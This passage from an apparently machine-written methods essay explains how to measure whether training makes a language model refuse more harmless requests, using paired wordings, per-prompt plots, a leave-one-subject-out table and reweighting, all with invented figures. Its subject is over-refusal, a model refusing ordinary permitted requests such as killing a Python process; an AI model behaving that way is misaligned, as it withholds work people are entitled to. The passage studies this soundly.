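In the second study, one pair of prompts might be "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?" If refusals rise only for the "kill" version, the word is the likely cause, since the request is the same. The developer would choose pairs from several subjects, so that a peculiarity of programming questions couldn't explain the result, and would record how it chose them.

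If refusals rise equally for both wordings of a question about poison, unlike in the other pairs, the model may be reacting to the subject rather than the wording. An analyst who reports only the average over the ten pairs would miss this.

Neither study can replace the other. The first could find a rise of 0.3 points without showing how to fix it. The second could correctly identify the cause even if users hardly ever write the kind of request it tests, so its average can't be used to estimate how often they will meet a refusal. A developer with a limited budget could run the first study to find out whether there is a problem worth fixing, and the second only if there is.

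### Making the most of a hand-picked set

Often the prompts already exist and researchers can't draw a new sample. The team in the invented study can still do a lot with its 40 prompts.

A paper whose prompts were not drawn at random should first plot the effect on every prompt, sorted from smallest to largest. To show how much the effects would vary by chance alone, it can simulate 40 prompts that all have the average refusal rate before training and the average rate after it, sort the simulated effects, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real effects rise much more steeply than the simulated ones, the training affects some prompts more than others.

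This plot needs repeated answers to each prompt. Suppose the refusal rate is near 50% and each version answers each prompt 20 times. Even if the true effect were the same on every prompt, the largest of 40 measured effects would typically be about 34 points above the average, or about 11 points with 200 answers per prompt. Asking each prompt only once is efficient for estimating an average but makes the plot almost useless, so a team might repeat only a random subset of its prompts.

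Next, the team can leave out one subject at a time and recalculate the average.

| Subject | Rise in refusals | Average without this subject | Share of real sensitive requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 4 | 14.0 | 50% |
| Household chemicals | 6 | 13.5 | 25% |
| Computer security | 40 | 5.0 | 5% |
| Violent history | 3 | 14.3 | 10% |
| Crime fiction | 7 | 13.3 | 10% |

*Invented figures. Rises and averages are in percentage points.*

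Leaving out computer security lowers the average from 12 points to 5, while leaving out any other subject changes it by about 2 points at most. The 12-point result is therefore mostly about computer security, and the team should report it that way.

The team shouldn't simply delete the security prompts and report 5, because Liben-Nowell and colleagues showed how easily choosing items after the fact can skew a result. If a prompt does deserve removal, for example because it turns out to be harmful, the team should explain why and publish the result with and without it.

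If the team knows how common each subject is, it can also reweight. With the shares in the last column, the average rise on sensitive requests is

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 6 + 0.05 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 7 = 6.5 \text{ points}$$

This is about half the original 12 and lies outside both of the narrower intervals calculated earlier. Those intervals allowed for an unlucky choice of prompts but not for giving computer security four times its real weight.

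The eight prompts about medicines may still differ from those real people send, and a second set by different writers is a good check on that. The team could ask pharmacists, locksmiths and novelists to write harmless requests based on their own work, without seeing the first set.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* likewise recommends using new materials when repeating an experiment. Having the original writers produce more prompts would be a weaker test, because the new prompts would probably share the quirks of the first set. Two halves of one source shared quirks in this way when Zhang and colleagues ranked alarming words.

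If the second set gives a similar rise on each subject, the team can be more confident in its estimate of 6.5 points. If the rise on medicines is 25 points instead of 4, the choice of writer matters more than the team's intervals reflected. Two sets are too few to measure how much results vary between writers, but they are enough to reveal a difference this large.

The last option is to limit the claim to the prompts tested. Westfall and colleagues imagine two titles for the same brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Almost any researcher would choose the second title. Coleman complained in 1964 that many studies of language would have little scientific point if their conclusions covered only the words tested.

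The narrow wording is still useful because it makes the flaw easier to notice, just as calling the accomplices Frank and Judy helped psychologists notice it. In the mind-attribution studies, the finding about animals would become a finding about five pairings of an animal with a trait, such as fish with free will. Sometimes the narrow claim is enough, as with the hospital's forty emergency questions.
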